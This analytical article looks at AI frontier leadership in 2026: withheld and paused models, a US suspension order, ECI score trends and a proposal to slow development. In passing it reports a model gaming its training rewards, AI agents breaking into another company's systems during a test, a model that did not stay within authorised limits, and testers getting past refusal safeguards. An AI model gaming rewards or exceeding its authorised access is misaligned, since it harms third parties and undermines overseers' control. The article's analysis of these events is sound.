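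Public rankings could miss the early stages of such a lead. By OpenAI's own measure, its unreleased model improves on GPT-6.2 Astra by more than GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra. A company whose models were speeding up its research might keep the best one for internal use, to protect its advantage or because it considered the model unsafe to release. Its actual lead would then grow while its public lead stayed small. To detect this, outsiders would need to know when companies finished training their internal models, as well as when they released them.

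## Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

Anthropic had already withheld its strongest model from the public in April 2026, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Over the next seven months, companies delayed or withheld several more models, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the US government told them to. These decisions changed which developer led for a few weeks at a time, but it is much harder to tell whether they also slowed progress at the frontier.

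### What companies held back

| 2026 | Decision | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to partners | Anthropic | About two months, until Fable 5 |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Anthropic | About a month |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | 18 days until the order ended |
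| Late June | OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6 | White House | A few weeks expected |
| Summer | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI holds its largest planned run | OpenAI | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic pauses its higher-risk training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

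According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments (the tasks its models practise on) and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

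Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.5 to the public that month, although the model seemed almost as capable as Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI relied on safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a way around them in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

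Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

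The White House also told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, as Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Altman told his staff that the government would approve customers one by one, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI's own pauses followed an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that this run restarted on 28 August and that the company had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release.

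In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI was pausing training of its latest models after further incidents. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

### The best model and the best released model

Epoch AI's record of ECI leaders doesn't depend on whether a model is available, so Fable 5 stayed in the lead during 19 days when no customer had access to it. If we count only models the public could use, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led again during those days, and Anthropic's time in the lead that summer falls from 86 days to 67.

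Other periods in 2026 also have different leaders under the two definitions:

| Period and yardstick | Best model the public could use | Best model that outsiders know of |
|---|---|---|
| Late April, ECI | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Possibly Mythos Preview (Anthropic), unscored |
| 12 June to 1 July, ECI | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| 28 October to 9 November, Artificial Analysis index | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
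| Late November, ECI | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, level | Possibly an unreleased OpenAI model |

Google's twelve days in first place on the Artificial Analysis index thus disappear if a model has to be generally available to count.

Mythos Preview could have a larger effect on the long-run record. If it was better than every OpenAI model from the beginning of April until Fable 5 came out, OpenAI's share of the days between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra would drop from 80% to 74%, which is the largest change it could make.

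The delay between training and release also helps explain Anthropic's sudden jump from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Anthropic was already training Mythos Preview in February, so much of that progress had probably happened months before the public saw it. The forecasters who extrapolated Anthropic's public scores in May were using results from models that were no longer its best.

Restricted access does not always mean a stronger model. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with weaker safeguards. Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work on the command line, where GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test. If both companies measured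 in the same way, GPT-6.2 Astra's score is about 77%, which is higher than that of Anthropic's restricted model.

Differences in how long companies wait before releasing a model can hide a real lead. Suppose two companies have the same public score and both improve by 14 points a year, but one releases its models a month after finishing them and the other waits four months. The slower company's best internal model is then further ahead by

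14 × 3 / 12 = 3.5 points

This is more than the usual gap between first and second place. The delays in the example are realistic. OpenAI was assessing GPT-6 Astra by 7 August, four weeks before releasing it. About four months passed between Mythos Preview's training in February and the release of the first public model of its class.

Outsiders have a few ways to estimate what a company is holding back, but none is precise. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code to score its own models internally. However, it added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly private, and few results link them to the public ones, so its scores can't be placed on Epoch's scale. OpenAI's text-prediction results suggest it has a better model than GPT-6.2 Astra, but they can't be converted into ECI points. Outside testers sometimes see a model early, but the company chooses what they see.

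Even pauses can go undisclosed for a while. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### Can the pauses be seen in the scores?

The table compares Epoch AI's trend line of 14 points a year with the best models released before and after the summer's pauses. It converts the two November scores of 174 to the September scale.

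| Model | Release | Score | Trend line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 165.3 | +1.7 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | about 171 | 168 | about +3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | about 171 | 168.2 | about +3 |

The frontier gained about 8.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, compared with about six expected from a trend of 14 to 15 points a year. These scores show no slowdown, and if anything progress was faster than before.

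GPT-6 Astra is a poor test of the training pauses, because OpenAI had probably done most of the work on it by July. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest run so far. *anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that Fable 5.1, released at about the same time, had probably finished training well before Anthropic's pause. The runs OpenAI held back were for later versions of Astra. If the delay affected any public model, it was most likely GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out 81 days after the largest run restarted and was still well above the trend.

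A short delay would be almost impossible to detect anyway. At 14 points a year, a delay of w weeks lowers the score on a given date by

points lost = 14 × w / 52

A two-week delay would put a model about half a point below the trend line, and a six-week delay would put it 1.6 points below. If record-setting models are normally distributed around the line with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, nine out of ten fall within two points of it, so a delay would have to reach about seven weeks to be noticeable from a single model. Epoch's interval for a single model is wider, about three points either way, or eleven weeks of progress. Averaging four consecutive record-setting models could reveal a delay of about four weeks, but only if it affected all four equally.

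The trend is also uncertain. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated a rate of 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. After six months, the two ends of that interval differ by 2.5 points, as much as nine weeks of progress.

The scores rule out a long stop in 2026, but they can't show that the pauses had no effect. Amodei believes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer because models are helping to build their successors. If he is right, the pauses could have slowed progress and still left the frontier above the old trend line. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research.

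New safety measures may cost more than the pauses did, because they are permanent. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. If this applied to all of its computing, and a tenfold difference in compute is worth at most 20 ECI points, the loss would be at most

20 × log10(1.2) = 1.6 points

or six weeks of progress. The real loss should be smaller, since OpenAI doesn't monitor pre-training in this way. Some safety work could also improve a model. Anthropic's freeze in April led it to repair broken training tasks, on which its models would otherwise have wasted computation.

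### Can companies choose the pace?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety research can keep up. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

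Amodei proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei claims that companies would keep their commercial advantage and the United States its lead in a coordinated slowdown, but he does not claim that one company can slow frontier AI development by itself.

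The usual objection is that a rival will take the place of anyone who slows down. Three of the decisions in 2026 show how quickly this can happen:

- When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI put a model with similar abilities in cybersecurity on the market.
- When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic stayed in first place on ECI for longer. A delay of four weeks, for example, would account for 28 of Fable 5's 86 days in the lead.
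- After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Google and Anthropic both passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores that would put a version halfway between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about level with Google's Carbon.

The objection is right that the frontier hardly depends on any one company when several are this close, but it overstates how much a company loses by holding back a model. Anthropic took the ECI record two months after it withheld Mythos Preview, and OpenAI took it back as soon as it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then drew level with Anthropic again in November despite shelving a model. Delays of several weeks shortened each company's time in first place but didn't stop it from competing for the lead. A much longer delay could do more harm, especially if customers moved to a rival.

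To buy the year that Amodei wants, the leading companies would have to halve their rate of progress for two years. Suppose all the American developers agreed to do this, while Chinese companies, about seven months behind, kept their current pace. The Chinese companies would draw level after

7 / (1 − 0.5) = 14 months

By then the Americans would have delayed the frontier by seven months. Their pace affects when Chinese developers catch up, but the delay always equals the original gap. Seven months is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, so he needs either China's cooperation or a larger gap. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports chip export controls and measures against distillation, which could both widen the gap. The gap might also close more slowly than this calculation implies, because Chinese developers would have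 fewer new American methods and models to learn from.

Political support for an agreement was weak. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei but President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei concedes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. In June, however, the US government had shown that it could stop a release within hours, and it had held back models from both leading companies. It could slow releases across the industry, but an order about customers does not stop a company from training its next model.

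Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether AI companies should police themselves and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. It was ahead on revenue, although OpenAI had retaken the ECI record on 3 September. A leading company has an interest in rules that make it harder for others to catch up. This conflict of interest is a reason to let someone else set the limits, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be unwise.

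Since September the companies have accepted more outside checks but have not released fewer models. Altman promised that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators, and METR and the AI Security Institute were among those that tested Fable 5.2 before its release. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) shows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November. Anthropic and OpenAI had both cut the price of their top model by 20%, to the same price. These releases and price cuts look like ordinary competition rather than a coordinated slowdown.

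Musk expects that research will not slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In that case, public scores would level off while the models inside the companies kept improving. Checking whether progress has really slowed therefore requires measuring internal models. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has proposed its text-prediction measure for this purpose. That measure would have missed the summer's pauses, which mostly affected reinforcement learning. A company could also stay within a limit on this measure and make faster progress in the later stages of training, so evaluators would need to track those stages too.
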